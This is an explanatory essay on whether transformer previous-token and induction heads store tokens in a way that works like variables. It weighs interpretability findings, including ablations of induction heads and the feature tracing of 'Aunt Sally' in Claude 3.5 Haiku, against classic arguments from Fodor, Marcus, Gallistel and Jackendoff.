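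Normalisation rescales the whole vector at a position, including the current token, so the strength of the previous-token record can depend on what else the vector contains. If the vector at "mat" is a fifth shorter than the vector at "cat", rescaling makes the record of "the" 25% stronger at "mat". When the final "the" in the running example is compared with these records to find earlier occurrences of "the", the match might score 16 at "cat" and 20 at "mat". After the softmax, "mat" would receive about 55 times as much attention as "cat", although both records contain the same word.

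MLPs can create a conjunctive code. For example, a neuron could receive 1 if the current token is "cat" and another 1 if the previous token is "the", subtract 1 from the total, and output the result if it is positive. It would output 1 for "cat" after "the" and 0 if either word were different. Adding this output to the residual stream doesn't remove the separate record of each word, so both kinds of code can exist at the same position.

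### Words made of several tokens

A fused code is useful when two tokens mean something together that neither means alone. Some models split "cardinals" into "card" and "inals", and neither piece refers to birds or baseball. The model has to recognise the combination and represent the word as a whole, which researchers call detokenization.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found that language models copy text in two ways. Token induction heads copy one token at a time, as in the standard induction circuit, while concept induction heads copy whole words. Llama-2-7b, for example, splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". When the model is about to copy the word, a token induction head attends to "window", the next token to copy, and a concept induction head attends to "ane", the token that completes the word.

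To find the concept heads, Feucht and colleagues used prompts that repeat a sequence ending in a word such as "waxwing", which is made up of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". They took each head's output from just before the second "waxwing" and inserted it into a prompt whose first half contained other tokens. If this made the second token, "ax", more likely, the head was probably carrying the whole word rather than only its first token. Some heads also promoted the second of several random tokens, but in every model the largest of these effects was at most a third as strong as the largest effect on real words and names.

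The experimenters then disabled each group of heads while the models copied or translated lists of ten words. Without the main token induction heads, Llama-2-7b could no longer copy nonsense tokens but could still translate. Without the main concept heads, it got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy literally. It could copy English words with either group disabled. Two other models behaved similarly, though Pythia-6.9b gave less clear results when the token heads were disabled.

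When Feucht and colleagues disabled 32 token induction heads, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it should have repeated, and Llama-3-8b rewrote a short Python loop as a different expression with the same meaning. The models had kept the content but lost access to the exact tokens.

Earlier work by the same group suggests that merging tokens into one code loses the separate record of which tokens came before. At the last token of a multi-token word, information about the previous tokens fades in early layers, and Feucht and colleagues suspect that detokenization causes this. If so, a code for "cardinals" would replace the record at "inals" that "card" came before it. The copying tests don't show whether a usable record survives there, because they scored only the first token of each answer.

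*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an early head in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that links the pieces of a split word or number. It attends from "ability" back to "interpret" in "interpretability", and from "776" back to "1" in "1776". When tested on different years, it attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, although the model splits every year up to 1999 in the same way. A general previous-token head would not be expected to stop at 1986. This head has learned particular combinations, which leaves the kind of gap expected from a conjunctive code.

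### "Aunt Sally"

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) shows both kinds of code in one example. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model continued it with "Sally". Their method splits each residual stream into features, which are directions that researchers label by the texts in which they are active. An attention score then becomes a sum of terms, each pairing a feature in the query with a feature in the key.

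At the first "Sally", a small group of heads attends back to "Aunt" and writes what looks like an ordinary previous-token feature, meaning "last token was Aunt". These heads attend to "Aunt" mainly because a "first name" feature in the query matches a "title preceding name" feature in the key. How strongly they record "Aunt" therefore depends on both words, as with the name-related pieces that Cao and colleagues found in GPT-2.

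At the second "Aunt", the induction heads search partly for any name and partly for names of aunts or uncles. The feature "name of an aunt or uncle" is a fused code, since it requires the current token to be a name and the previous token to be a title such as "Aunt" or "Uncle". It is less specific than the record because it doesn't distinguish between those titles. If the text had mentioned both Aunt Sally and Uncle Bob, this feature alone couldn't have determined which name the model should repeat.

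Kamath and colleagues reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" in the keys of the heads that mattered most, about 3% to 10% of the model's heads. The model then stopped performing induction and predicted common names for aunts instead. Induction in this example evidently depends on the fused feature, even though the more specific record is present at the same position.

A longer name gives a different result. When a text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends at "Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". A "Mary" feature in the query matches a "token after 'Mary'" feature in the key, and aunt-or-uncle features also match each other. Kamath and colleagues found no strong terms that combine "Mary" with the aunt-or-uncle feature. The model therefore adds an exact match on the previous token to a looser match on the kind of name.

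The feature "token after 'Mary'" could be a conjunctive code that fuses "Mary" with the role of previous token. A list of features can't rule this out, because it gives each stored token its own entry whether or not the entries share any structure. To test for shared structure, one could fit a linear map from the "current token is X" directions to the "token after X" directions on half of the vocabulary, then use it to predict the "token after X" directions for the other half. Accurate predictions would show that the model builds these directions from the tokens by a common rule, while poor ones would suggest that it learned them separately.

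Later heads often match fused features even when they copy literally. In one example from Luger and colleagues, a head attends from "gleam" at the end of a line of verse to the line break after "dream". The query feature represents the sound of "gleam", and the key feature represents a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break, as any induction head would.

### Are the constituents really there?

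Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 critique, as Russin and colleagues reconstruct it, poses a dilemma for neural networks. If a network has no structured representations, it can't explain why anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". If it has them, it merely implements a classical symbol system, and psychologists learn nothing new from it at the level of thought.

Smolensky argued that tensor products have structure without being classical. A classical system builds a complex expression by joining copies of its parts, just as the written phrase "the cat" contains the word "cat". In a tensor product representation, the parts overlap on the same units, but other processes can still respond to them through unbinding.

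Fodor and McLaughlin (1990) denied that a sum of role-filler bindings has the fillers as classical constituents. Aydede (1997), in *Language of Thought*, quotes their condition that such a constituent "is tokened whenever" the whole "is tokened". To token a symbol is to produce an actual instance of it. When a network activates the sum of two bindings, it produces the sum but not the patterns for the separate fillers. Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that these fillers can't cause anything, so no process can be sensitive to them, and that the vector at most represents a structure it doesn't have.

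The stored token seems to be a counterexample to the causal part of this argument. The head computes $M e(\text{the})$ as a separate vector before adding it to $e(\text{cat})$, and a later head's key weights can largely pull the two apart again. In the GPT-2 experiment with "ninja turtle pirate", moving the record of "ninja" to "pirate" and doubling it made "pirate" the most likely next word. If the record had been only a description of the sum, this change shouldn't have redirected the prediction.

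According to Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), an internal state represents something if it reliably carries information about it, later processing uses that information, and the state can be in error. Error requires a standard for what the state is supposed to represent. For a previous-token head, training could supply that standard by favouring a head that records the preceding token. A trace of "cat" that diffuse attention leaves at "on" would then be a small error, and a later head that attended to "on" because of it would be using false information.

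Fodor and McLaughlin's side still has a good case. Any vector can be written as the sum of two others in infinitely many ways, so writing one as $e(\text{cat}) + M e(\text{the})$ doesn't make those two terms its parts. The best answer is that the model's weights single out this way of dividing the vector, since one head writes along these directions and another reads along them. A harder objection to answer is that a classical symbol stays the same when it moves. The written word "the" has the same letters wherever it appears, but the model represents it as $e(\text{the})$ in one role and $M e(\text{the})$ in the other. Merged words raise a further difficulty, because if the code for "cardinals" survives while the record of "card" fades, the whole can exist without the part, which the definition of a classical constituent rules out.

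Both sides can be largely right. Fodor and McLaughlin stipulate their definition of a classical constituent, so experiments can't refute it, and a previous-token record isn't guaranteed to meet it. But they also make an empirical claim, that a part without its own separate instance can't affect later processing. Aydede notes that they give little argument for this claim, and the evidence from induction heads counts against it. He also argues that explicit parts were never essential to a language of thought. On his view, a system needs a syntax for building complex representations from simpler ones, and processes that respond to that structure. An induction head responds to the stored token, but a single role for the preceding token is very little syntax.

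Success would also expose the head to the other half of the dilemma, because a subspace that always holds the previous token looks much like a register in a conventional computer. But Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an architecture that guarantees systematic behaviour, whereas a transformer is only capable of learning it. Training can produce a head that records almost any token, or one that links "1" to "776" and ignores "987". Russin and colleagues report Robert Hadley's reply that a programmer can also make a classical system behave unsystematically. This weakens the contrast, because even a classical system's guarantee depends on more than its architecture.

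## Does the stored token work like the value of a variable?

In the program line `x = 3`, the variable has a name, a place in memory and a value. The record of "cat" at the first "sat" resembles a value in how it is stored, because the previous-token head writes to the same subspace whatever the word is. The resemblance is weaker when the model reads the record, because the induction head uses it to find "sat" rather than to retrieve "cat", so "cat" works more like the variable's name than its value.

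### Marcus's five requirements

Marcus (2001) uses a puzzle in *The Algebraic Mind* to show what variables are for. Suppose that 1010 goes with 1010, 0100 with 0100, 1110 with 1110, and 0000 with 0000. What goes with 1111? People answer 1111, although 1110 would fit the examples just as well, since they all end in 0. Marcus trained a small network, with one input unit and one output unit for each digit, on numbers ending in 0. Given 1111, it generally answered 1110.

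The cause lies in the learning rule. It changes a connection in proportion to the activity of the unit that the connection comes from, so connections from a unit that is always 0 never change. It also adjusts the connections into each output unit according to that unit's own error. Practice at copying the first three digits therefore doesn't teach the network to copy the fourth. People seem to learn a rule, $f(x) = x$, in which $x$ can be anything. According to Marcus, a system that generalises in this way needs:

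- a way to distinguish variables from their instances, the particular values they take
- a way to represent relations between variables, such as $y = x + 2$
- a way to bind an instance to a variable
- operations that apply to arbitrary instances, as copying applies to any input
- a way to learn relations between variables from examples

A previous-token head meets the criteria on this list fairly well. The subspace is distinct from the vector that occupies it, and writing the vector into the subspace binds the variable to an instance. The model learns a relation in training, namely that the previous token at $t$ equals the current token at $t-1$. The OV map $M$ applies to any embedding.

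Marcus doesn't count looking something up in a table as an operation over variables. A table could cover a finite vocabulary, but $M$ is too small to be one. In GPT-2 small, the two matrices that make up $M$ have 2 × 768 × 64 = 98,304 entries, or about two per token, while a table with an arbitrary 64-number record for each of 50,000 tokens would need 3.2 million.

$M$ also avoids the problem with the fourth digit. Token embeddings are spread over the same dimensions, so training $M$ to copy "cat" also changes entries used to copy "mat". The problem can return in the embeddings, because each token has its own, and no example adjusts the embedding of a token that never occurs in training. This may partly explain why the transformers trained by Smolensky and colleagues failed on symbols that appeared in training only in one-symbol exercises.

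The value of a variable can be compared as well as copied. Marcus and his collaborators found that seven-month-old infants seem able to compare words. The infants heard two minutes of "sentences" with one pattern, such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li". They then looked longer at a flashing light when its loudspeaker played new words in a different pattern, such as "wo fe fe". Recognising the second pattern means noticing that a word is the same as the one before it, whatever the word is. An induction head can use its weights to make this comparison. At the second "fe", the query contains "fe" and the key at the same position contains the stored previous token, also "fe", so the attention score is high, as it would be for any repeated word.

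Chuma, Otsuka and Sato (2026), in *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind*, restate Marcus's three conditions for an operation over variables. The operation's definition must not depend on the value, it must have the same effect on every value, and the relation between variable and value must be recoverable from the output. The previous-token record can approximately meet the last condition if a later component can undo $M$, but this would not show that any component actually recovers the token.

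### Writing now and reading later

Marcus thinks many binding schemes are limited because they don't store anything. He borrows an example from Jackendoff and Mataric, in which someone who normally parks in lot L parks in lot E one morning and remembers this in the evening, though it happened only once. Marcus suggests that the brain stores such information in registers, which hold a value until something changes it. He distinguishes registers from instructions such as "copy" and "compare", which operate on the values that registers hold.

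This kind of memory is central to Charles Gallistel and Adam King's book *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009). As Nagle, Stevensen and Ball (2021) explain in *Is addressable memory required for spatial cognition*, Gallistel and King claim that human and animal cognition depends on memory that is read-write, addressable and symbolic. "Read-write" means that storage is separate from processing and that information comes back unaltered.

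*Learning and Representation* (Gallistel, 2008) describes how an animal finding its way home can keep track of its position by adding each new movement to the sum of the earlier ones. If an insect walks three metres from its nest, rests, and walks two metres further in the same direction, its brain has to add two to a stored three. If the stored number shrank during the rest, the brain would represent the insect as moving closer to its nest while it sat still.

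A network could instead remember the past by going into a different state for each possible history. In *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, Shea (2021) explains Gallistel and King's objection that the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $4 \times 10^{37}$ possible texts of eight tokens. A system that writes each token to memory needs only eight memory locations to store any one of these texts.

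The memory must also be addressable, and for Gallistel and King, variable binding depends on indirect addressing. Canisius' *How Indirect Addressing Works*, a set of course pages, explains the idea with a simple teaching computer. In direct addressing, the address is part of the instruction. For example, `LOD 2500` loads whatever is in memory location 2500, and it can't load from location 2501 unless someone rewrites it.

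With indirect addressing, the program looks up the address while it runs. Suppose that the memory contains the following:

| Location | 1000 | 2501 | 2502 | 2503 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | 2502 | the | cat | sat |

A small program could then do this:

```
address = contents of location 1000      (2502)
word    = contents of location address   ("cat")
```

If another part of the program changes the number in location 1000 to 2503, the same two lines return "sat". Location 1000 is a *pointer*, a variable whose value is an address. Pointers let one piece of code work through a list, or use a location that the programmer couldn't know in advance.

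Gallistel and King wrote that variable binding was an unsolved problem for neural networks because they lacked an addressable read-write memory. A review of their book, *challenging neuroscience to explain cognition* (2010), replies that digital computers are a very specialised kind of neural network. This is a good answer to the claim that no network could have such a memory, but it doesn't show whether a network that learns from examples will develop one.

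### Millière and Buckner's argument

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, argue that the induction circuit has something close to it. For a text of the form [A][B] … [A], their argument has three premises:

1. The previous-token head stores [A] at the position of [B], whatever [A] is. The computation is therefore what Shea calls non-content-specific.
2. The head stores [A] in a dedicated subspace of the residual stream.
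3. A different head in a later layer accesses the contents of that subspace. The circuit thus separates storage from use, a distinction that is crucial to computation over bound variables.

They conclude that the subspace operates "rather like a variable in a classical symbolic program", and that the circuit is "somewhat analogous" to indirect addressing. They are cautiously claiming a similarity of function, so their argument could succeed even if the subspace lacked some properties of a variable in a computer program.

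According to the abstract of a talk by Millière at the Australian National University, attention makes "fuzzy variable binding" possible, in contrast to classical binding of discrete symbols. Attention is fuzzy partly because it can match tokens that are similar but not identical. In an example from Millière and Buckner, a text mentions a cat that sat on the mat and later reaches "The dog". An induction head might then predict "sat", although "dog" and "sat" have never appeared next to each other.

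This takes little similarity, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that the text is "the cat sat on the mat . the dog", that the query "dog" has an overlap of 0.3 with the record of "cat" and no overlap with anything else, and that the head multiplies its scores by 20 before the softmax. The position of "sat" then gets a weight of $e^6 \approx 403$, against 1 for each of the other eight positions, or about 98% of the attention. In a conventional program, looking up "dog" in a table that has no entry for it would return an error or nothing. The induction head returns the best match, unless it has learned to put its attention somewhere harmless when all the matches are poor. This is useful for prediction, but it means that looking up one variable can return the value of another.

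### Does "whatever the token is" imply a variable?

Shea distinguishes computations by why they give good results. A network that labels pictures maps some patterns to "train" and others to "cherry", and each mapping is right only because of what those particular patterns and labels represent. Shea calls this kind of computation content-specific. The inference from "all sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" to "Abe flies" is non-content-specific, since it works equally well for robins.

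But the inference about Abe concerns sparrows, flying and a particular bird, and it contains no variables. Shea contrasts it with an algebraic identity in $x$, which does use variables, and says that non-content-specific computation is a more general category than computation with variables. Millière and Buckner's first premise therefore can't establish by itself that the circuit uses a variable.

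Shea gives the example of game-playing systems that store each situation they encounter, along with the reward that followed. Such a system compares a new situation with all the stored ones and averages their rewards, giving more weight to similar situations. Shea says this computation works on specific memories, not variables. An induction head does nearly the same thing when it compares a query with stored keys and takes a weighted sum of values. If the game-playing system doesn't use variables, the induction head probably doesn't either.

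Millière and Buckner could reply that Shea's notion of a variable is too narrow for their purpose. Shea describes variables as representations whose content is yet to be specified, like the $x$ in an algebraic identity. But a variable in a running program normally has a content. After `x = 3`, the memory location contains 3, and a later instruction works on that 3. In this sense, a stored memory could be the current value of a variable. I think this reply is right, but the argument then depends mostly on the other two premises.

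The premise is also only roughly true of large models. Some heads that link neighbouring tokens respond to particular combinations. For example, one head in Claude 3.5 Haiku connects the pieces of years only up to 1986. Shea treated GPT-3's handling of a long prompt as largely content-specific, but noted evidence that some transformer components are more general. The induction circuit is one of the better examples of a general component. It compares the current token with one record per position, so the computation it needs grows with the length of the text, not with the number of possible texts.

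### Is storage separate from use?

The second premise, that the record has its own subspace, holds well in small transformers but less cleanly in large ones, where the record may partly overlap with the current token. Even with a dedicated subspace, Gallistel and King's condition that information comes back unaltered holds only approximately, because $M$ compresses the token, whereas a computer copies every bit of a value.

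The case for separate storage is stronger. The previous-token head writes "cat" at position 3 before anything uses it, and the induction head may use it six or a thousand tokens later. The record doesn't fade in between, so it would pass Gallistel's test with the resting insect. The model also doesn't have to change its weights to store it.

*The Unstoppable Rise of Computational Linguistics in Deep Learning* (2020) states that attention-based models have variable binding and that sequential LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes a text one word at a time, do not. Its examples include translation models, whose attention weights link each word of the translation to words of the original. These links connect one position with another, so they don't show whether a token stored at a position is the value of a variable.

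The separation is less complete than it is in a computer, where any instruction can read a register in its original form. When a language model generates text, the software normally keeps each head's keys and values for earlier positions and discards the residual streams they came from. By the time the second "cat" arrives, all that remains of the record for the induction head is a key already computed with that head's own weights. The result is the same as if the head had read the residual stream at that moment, but each head in a later layer has its own precomputed version of the record.

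### Two lookups in one table

The third premise also depends on what it means to access the stored token. Three positions of the running example are enough to show the difficulty:

| Position | Previous token | Current token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | the | cat |
| 3 | cat | sat |
| 4 | sat | on |

Reading a variable means asking, "What is the previous token at position 3?" One goes to the row for position 3, looks in the middle column and gets "cat". The induction head's question is, "Where is the previous token 'cat'?" It searches the middle column for "cat", finds it in the row for position 3 and returns "sat" from the last column. As code, the two lookups are:

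```
previous[3]                                     gives "cat"
current[s], for the s where previous[s] = "cat" gives "sat"
```

The first lookup returns the stored token, while the second uses it to find an answer that comes from somewhere else. *The Coding Question* (Gallistel, 2017) defines address-addressable memory as memory from which one retrieves a message by specifying its location. The induction head instead uses some of the contents to find the message, as in what computer scientists call content-addressable memory. Feucht and colleagues accordingly describe the head as scanning for previous-token information.

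The stored token therefore corresponds to an address in indirect addressing, not a value. In the small program, location 1000 contained the number 2502, which led to "cat". In the induction circuit, the current token "cat" acts as the pointer and leads to "sat". The record of "cat" at position 3 corresponds to the address 2502, the label used to find the right place, and "sat" corresponds to the contents. The analogy is good. The main difference is that a computer's addresses are unique, while several positions in a text can have the same label.

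Programming languages similarly separate a variable's name from its value. University of Texas' *Variable Binding Again* explains that a variable is bound to a storage location, which holds the value. The induction circuit fits this description closely if "cat" is the name, position 3 is the location and "sat" is the value. Smolensky's account of the induction head likewise treats "cat" as the role and "sat" as the filler. On this reading, the circuit performs a kind of variable binding in which the variable is "what came after 'cat'" rather than "the previous token".

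A defender of Millière and Buckner can still say that the head uses the stored token as a value. To search the middle column, the head has to compare the previous token at every position with "cat". Each comparison tests the contents of a known place, much as a program does with `if x == "cat"`. Marcus names "compare" alongside "copy" as an instruction that manipulates the values in registers. The operation is the same even though an induction head makes these comparisons at all positions at once.

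This seems enough to count as a limited use of a variable. A program that reads `x` can print the value, add to it or assign it to `y`, but the comparison yields only a score for how well the record matches one candidate. To identify the stored token from scores alone, the model would have to try up to 50,000 candidates. Real heads can combine several comparisons. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that a position following a two-token match draws more than twice as much attention as one following a single-token match, and one following a three-token match draws even more. It also reports that classic induction heads account for less than 2% of attention on ordinary prose, so this kind of search is a small part of what attention does there.

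Searching by value is a useful form of memory in its own right. Nagle and colleagues describe how western scrub jays hide food in thousands of places and later avoid hidden food if they have since learned that it is perishable. A jay needs to recall both what is at a given hiding place and where it hid a particular food. In considering whether such behaviour requires addresses, Nagle and colleagues discuss the correlation matrix memory, which retrieves patterns by association. *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (2016) suggests that variable binding could have evolved from memories like the jay's, perhaps together with content-addressable memory. It quotes a definition by Marcus and colleagues, in which binding ties a variable to an arbitrary instantiation, temporarily or permanently. The definition does not specify how a system retrieves what it has bound.

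The previous-token record could also support the other lookup. An MLP at position 3 has access to the record there, so it could respond to "cat" as the previous token without searching for anything. The "name of an aunt or uncle" feature that Kamath and colleagues found presumably arises in a similar way. An attention head could also copy "cat" from the record to another position, but its OV map would have to read from the previous-token subspace, whereas an induction head uses that subspace for its keys.

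### Where is the role?

The model has a vector for the stored "cat" but none for its role, which training has built into the weights. In Shea's terms, the token is represented explicitly and its role implicitly. An explicit representation is a physical item on which a computation operates, while implicit information lies in how the system moves from one such item to another. Shea gives the example of the constant π, which is implicit when it is built into a processor's responses and not stored in memory.

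Chuma and colleagues' binding scheme shows what an explicit role would add. Both role and filler are strings of binary digits. The scheme shifts the filler and combines it with the role by XOR, which gives 1 wherever two digits differ. With a simple rotation as the shift, the filler 0011 becomes 0110, and combining it with the role 1010 gives 1100. Unbinding combines 1100 with 1010 again to get 0110, then rotates it back to 0011. As with Smolensky's tensor products, the role is an input to both binding and unbinding, so the same operations can work with whatever role another process supplies.

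A program can pass a pointer to a procedure, which then works on whichever variable the pointer selects. No part of the induction circuit can take "previous token" as an input on one occasion and "the token two back" on another. Searching for the token two back needs different weights, which training has to find separately. The model has learned to use one particular place, so one could argue that it has no general ability to use variables and that the previous-token head's record is not the value of a variable.

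The reply is that computers have fixed places too. In the Canisius computer, `LOD` always puts its result in the A register, which is identified by the wiring and not by its contents. The address in `LOD 2500` is also fixed, yet programmers routinely use such instructions for ordinary variables. Marcus counts an even simpler system as meeting all five requirements. In this example, a single unit is the variable, its activity is the value, and a connection of strength 1 copies the value to another unit. Nothing represents the variable except the unit itself.

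A language model can't rewrite its weights while it processes a text, whereas a program can change an instruction such as `LOD 2500`, because the instruction is stored in memory. According to the Canisius pages, some very old computers rewrote their own load instructions in this way. This difference doesn't extend to the A register, which no program can turn into another register but which still holds values that the program can change and use.

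The reply succeeds for variables in the sense of registers, because a role doesn't need its own representation for its filler to be a value. But the model can't choose between roles the way a pointer chooses between locations. If we write the memory as an array, `previous[s]`, attention selects the position `s` while the model runs, but training fixes the role `previous`. In the programs that Wu and colleagues used, by contrast, the variable's name is a token, so the text gives the model something to represent.

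A question in ordinary language can also specify a role. Suppose someone gives a large model the running example and asks, "Which word comes before 'sat'?" The word "before" specifies the role, and replacing it with "after" changes the correct answer. The model could find "sat" and read the record stored there, which would be the first lookup in the table. It could also locate "sat" and attend to the position before it, without using the record. Replacing the "cat" stored at "sat" with "mat" would help distinguish the two methods. If the answer changed to "mat", the model would be reading the stored token as a value, and the question would have selected which value to read.

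## Can it handle repeated items, changed values and nested structure?

A previous-token head can record the same word at any number of positions without mixing up the records. But the records alone don't determine which one a later head should use, and a previous-token head can't replace a value already stored. A chain of such heads can store one bound pair inside another, but the nesting always follows the order of the words. Other parts of a transformer can largely compensate for these limits.

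### Jackendoff's problem of two

In *Foundations of Language* (2002), the linguist Ray Jackendoff set four challenges for theories of how the brain represents structure. As van der Velde and de Kamps (2006) explain in *Neural blackboard architectures of combinatorial structures in cognition*, they are:

- A sentence needs many bindings at once, mostly in combinations that the listener has never met before.
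- The same word can occur twice with different partners, which Jackendoff called the problem of 2.
- Rules apply to variables. Whoever receives an object owns it, whatever the object is.
- The same structure must be able to exist in working memory, as neural activity, and in long-term memory, as changed connections.

Jackendoff illustrates the problem of 2 with "The little star's beside a big star". If the word "star" always activates the same units, its second occurrence only reactivates what is already active, and the result could equally represent one star that is both little and big. Separate units for the two occurrences would prevent this, but van der Velde and de Kamps object that the cats in "cat chases mouse" and "dog bites cat" would then be different kinds of animals. Fodor and Pylyshyn raised much the same objection to "Mary-actor" and "Mary-patient".

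A transformer avoids both difficulties. In "the little star is beside the big star", the word "star" appears at positions 3 and 8. Both positions use the same embedding and the same weights, so what the model has learned about stars is available at both. The previous-token head adds "little" at position 3 and "big" at position 8. This works only because each adjective directly precedes its noun. In "a star that is little", the head would record "a" at "star".

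Two positions also represent two occurrences of a word, which may or may not refer to different things. *Short-Term Memory and Long-Term Memory are Still Different* (2017) gives the example "The young boy saw the boy who was singing", where the listener has to understand that there are two boys, one young and the other singing. If the star example continued with "the big star is red", the text would contain "star" three times but describe only two stars. The second and third "star" would both have "big" recorded as the previous token. This is a useful clue that they refer to the same star, but the model needs other components to draw that conclusion.

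### Gayler's reply

Gayler (2003) argued in *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience* that vector symbolic architectures meet all four challenges. His version binds two vectors by multiplying them entry by entry. If all entries are 1 or −1, multiplying by the same vector twice changes nothing, so multiplying little ∗ star by "star" recovers "little". Binding takes one step and works as well for new combinations as for familiar ones. The first challenge requires binding on a large scale. Gayler counted about 130 items and 160 relations in Jackendoff's diagram of the star sentence, while a previous-token head makes seven bindings in the eight-token version.

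Simply adding the vectors for two stars doesn't represent two stars, because star + star is just a longer vector for "star". Binding each star to its size helps, but Gayler shows that it isn't enough for a little star and a red star:

$$\text{little} * \text{star} + \text{red} * \text{star} = (\text{little} + \text{red}) * \text{star}$$

The right-hand side could describe a single star that is little and red. The same algebra applies to "little" and "big", where we avoid the confusion only because we know that nothing is both.

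Gayler's solution is to give each star a label, called a frame, and bind it to all of that star's properties:

$$\text{frame}_1 * (\text{kind} * \text{star} + \text{size} * \text{little}) + \text{frame}_2 * (\text{kind} * \text{star} + \text{colour} * \text{red})$$

The network can compute each frame's label by rearranging the entries of the frame's contents in a fixed way. Two frames with identical contents therefore get identical labels, and nothing distinguishes them.

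In a transformer, position takes the place of the frame and keeps two records apart even when their contents are the same. But if a later head averages the vectors of the two stars, they merge again, as "on" and "mat" did in the earlier example.

The fourth challenge remains difficult for transformers. Gayler says that most neural networks hold working memory in vectors and long-term memory in matrices of connections, so the two can't represent the same item in the same form. Transformers have this split too, since reading a text doesn't change their weights. Gayler's scheme uses vectors for both, but he concedes that no existing system of this kind could decide from its input which structure to build. A transformer learns to do at least some of this in training.

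### Two records of "the"

In "the cat sat on the mat . the", the induction head at position 8 matches two records of "the" as the previous token, one at "cat" (position 2) and one at "mat" (position 6). These records are stored separately, but the head can blend the information it retrieves from the two positions.

Write $a$ and $b$ for the match scores at "cat" and "mat", and suppose that all other scores are negligible. The softmax gives the two positions the weights

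$$A_{8,2} = \frac{e^a}{e^a + e^b}, \qquad A_{8,6} = \frac{e^b}{e^a + e^b}$$

With equal scores, each weight is one half. If $C$ is the induction head's OV map and copies only the current token, the head writes $\tfrac12 C e(\text{cat}) + \tfrac12 C e(\text{mat})$.

This blend is a weaker prediction than it looks, because a word's probability depends exponentially on the score the model gives it, called a logit. Suppose a full-strength copy raises a word's logit by 12 and all 50,000 words in the vocabulary otherwise have equal logits. A single match then gives the copied word a probability of 76%. With two equal matches, each copied word's logit rises by only 6, and each gets a probability of 0.8%. In a real model the drop in probability would be smaller, because other components already favour nouns after "the" and the contributions of several induction heads add up.

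Unequal scores have the opposite problem, since a small difference can decide the prediction. With the same copying strength, the results are:

| Lead of "mat" in match score | Weight on "cat" | Weight on "mat" | Odds of predicting "mat" over "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 19 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 256 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | about 9,300 to 1 |

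A lead of 1 is 5% of a score of 20, and normalisation alone produced a lead of 4 in the earlier example. The model would then strongly favour "mat" without good reason.

Smolensky and colleagues avoid blends in their hand-built network by making each position attend to a single match. By default this is the leftmost match, so the network would answer "cat". If set to use the rightmost match, it would answer "mat". Neither rule uses any information about which answer is right.

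### Longer stored contexts

More context can distinguish the two records, but not in the running example as written. The first "the" has nothing before it, the second follows "on", and the last follows a full stop, so the token before "the" doesn't help.

Storing the token two back as well as the previous one helps when the text is "the cat sat on the mat . the cat sat on the". Three earlier positions store "the" as their previous token, two at "cat" and one at "mat". An induction head that matches only one token scores them equally and puts two thirds of its attention on "cat", so it favours "the cat sat on the cat". If the model also stores the token two back, and each matching token adds 10 to the score, "mat" scores 20 and each "cat" scores 10, because the final "the" follows "on", as does the "the" before "mat". "Mat" then gets more than 99.9% of the attention. Olsson and colleagues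 allow for this in their definition of an induction head, which may match recent tokens as well as the current one.

*A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) studied how models resolve such ambiguities. Its sequences consisted of chunks that contain the same tokens in different orders. With the chunks "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a", for example, "c" is followed by "a" in the second chunk and by "b" in the third. The main version used four orderings of the same eight random tokens. Each ordering appeared eight times, in shuffled order, for a total of 256 tokens. A harder version arranged the chunks into larger repeating groups.

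Three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, learned in context to predict both kinds of sequence accurately. Disabling all induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance and severely impaired the third, while disabling the same number of other heads had little effect. Induction heads in early layers attended to every token that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, while some in later layers came to attend more to the tokens that had followed it in the right kind of chunk.

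The researchers then looked for the source of the later heads' information. One candidate in the 1.5-billion-parameter model was head 4 of layer 13, which attends to the previous token. When they disabled it, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed the current one, but almost completely lost its preference for the right chunk. Saanum and colleagues conclude that previous-token heads can pass context along in a chain, each copying what earlier ones have collected. This explanation is reasonable, and other heads presumably still supplied the immediate previous token, which would explain why the induction head could still find tokens that had followed the current one. But disabling a whole head doesn't show which tokens it carried information about, so the experiment is only indirect evidence for a chain.

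They also found a head that attends to several preceding tokens at once. This collects context more quickly, but it can lose the tokens' order if the head weights them equally.

A longer record of neighbouring words can't resolve every ambiguity. In another test by Saanum and colleagues, a text mentions San Antonio with the Alamo and San Francisco with the Golden Gate Bridge, then says that seeing the Alamo made the writer realise how much they liked "San". A later induction head attended more to "Antonio", while an early one attended about equally to "Antonio" and "Francisco". The words directly before the three occurrences of "San" are "visited", "and" and "liked", so an exact match on two tokens would find nothing. The model has to use the connection between the Alamo and San Antonio, which it could take from the text or from training.

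### Changing a stored value

If a program runs `x = "cat"` and then `x = "mat"`, the second line replaces the value, but an attention head can only add to what is already there. If one head has written $M e(\text{cat})$ at a position and another writes $M e(\text{mat})$ there through the same map, the subspace contains their sum, and unbinding returns a blend. According to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), people who design transformers by hand usually avoid this problem by having each layer add only to parts of the vector that are still zero.

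Smolensky and colleagues give an update that does replace a value. Let $T$ be a tensor product representation, $r$ the vector for the role to change, $u$ its dual vector, and $f$ the new filler. In the notation used for tensor products above, the update is

$$T' = T + (f - T u) \otimes r$$

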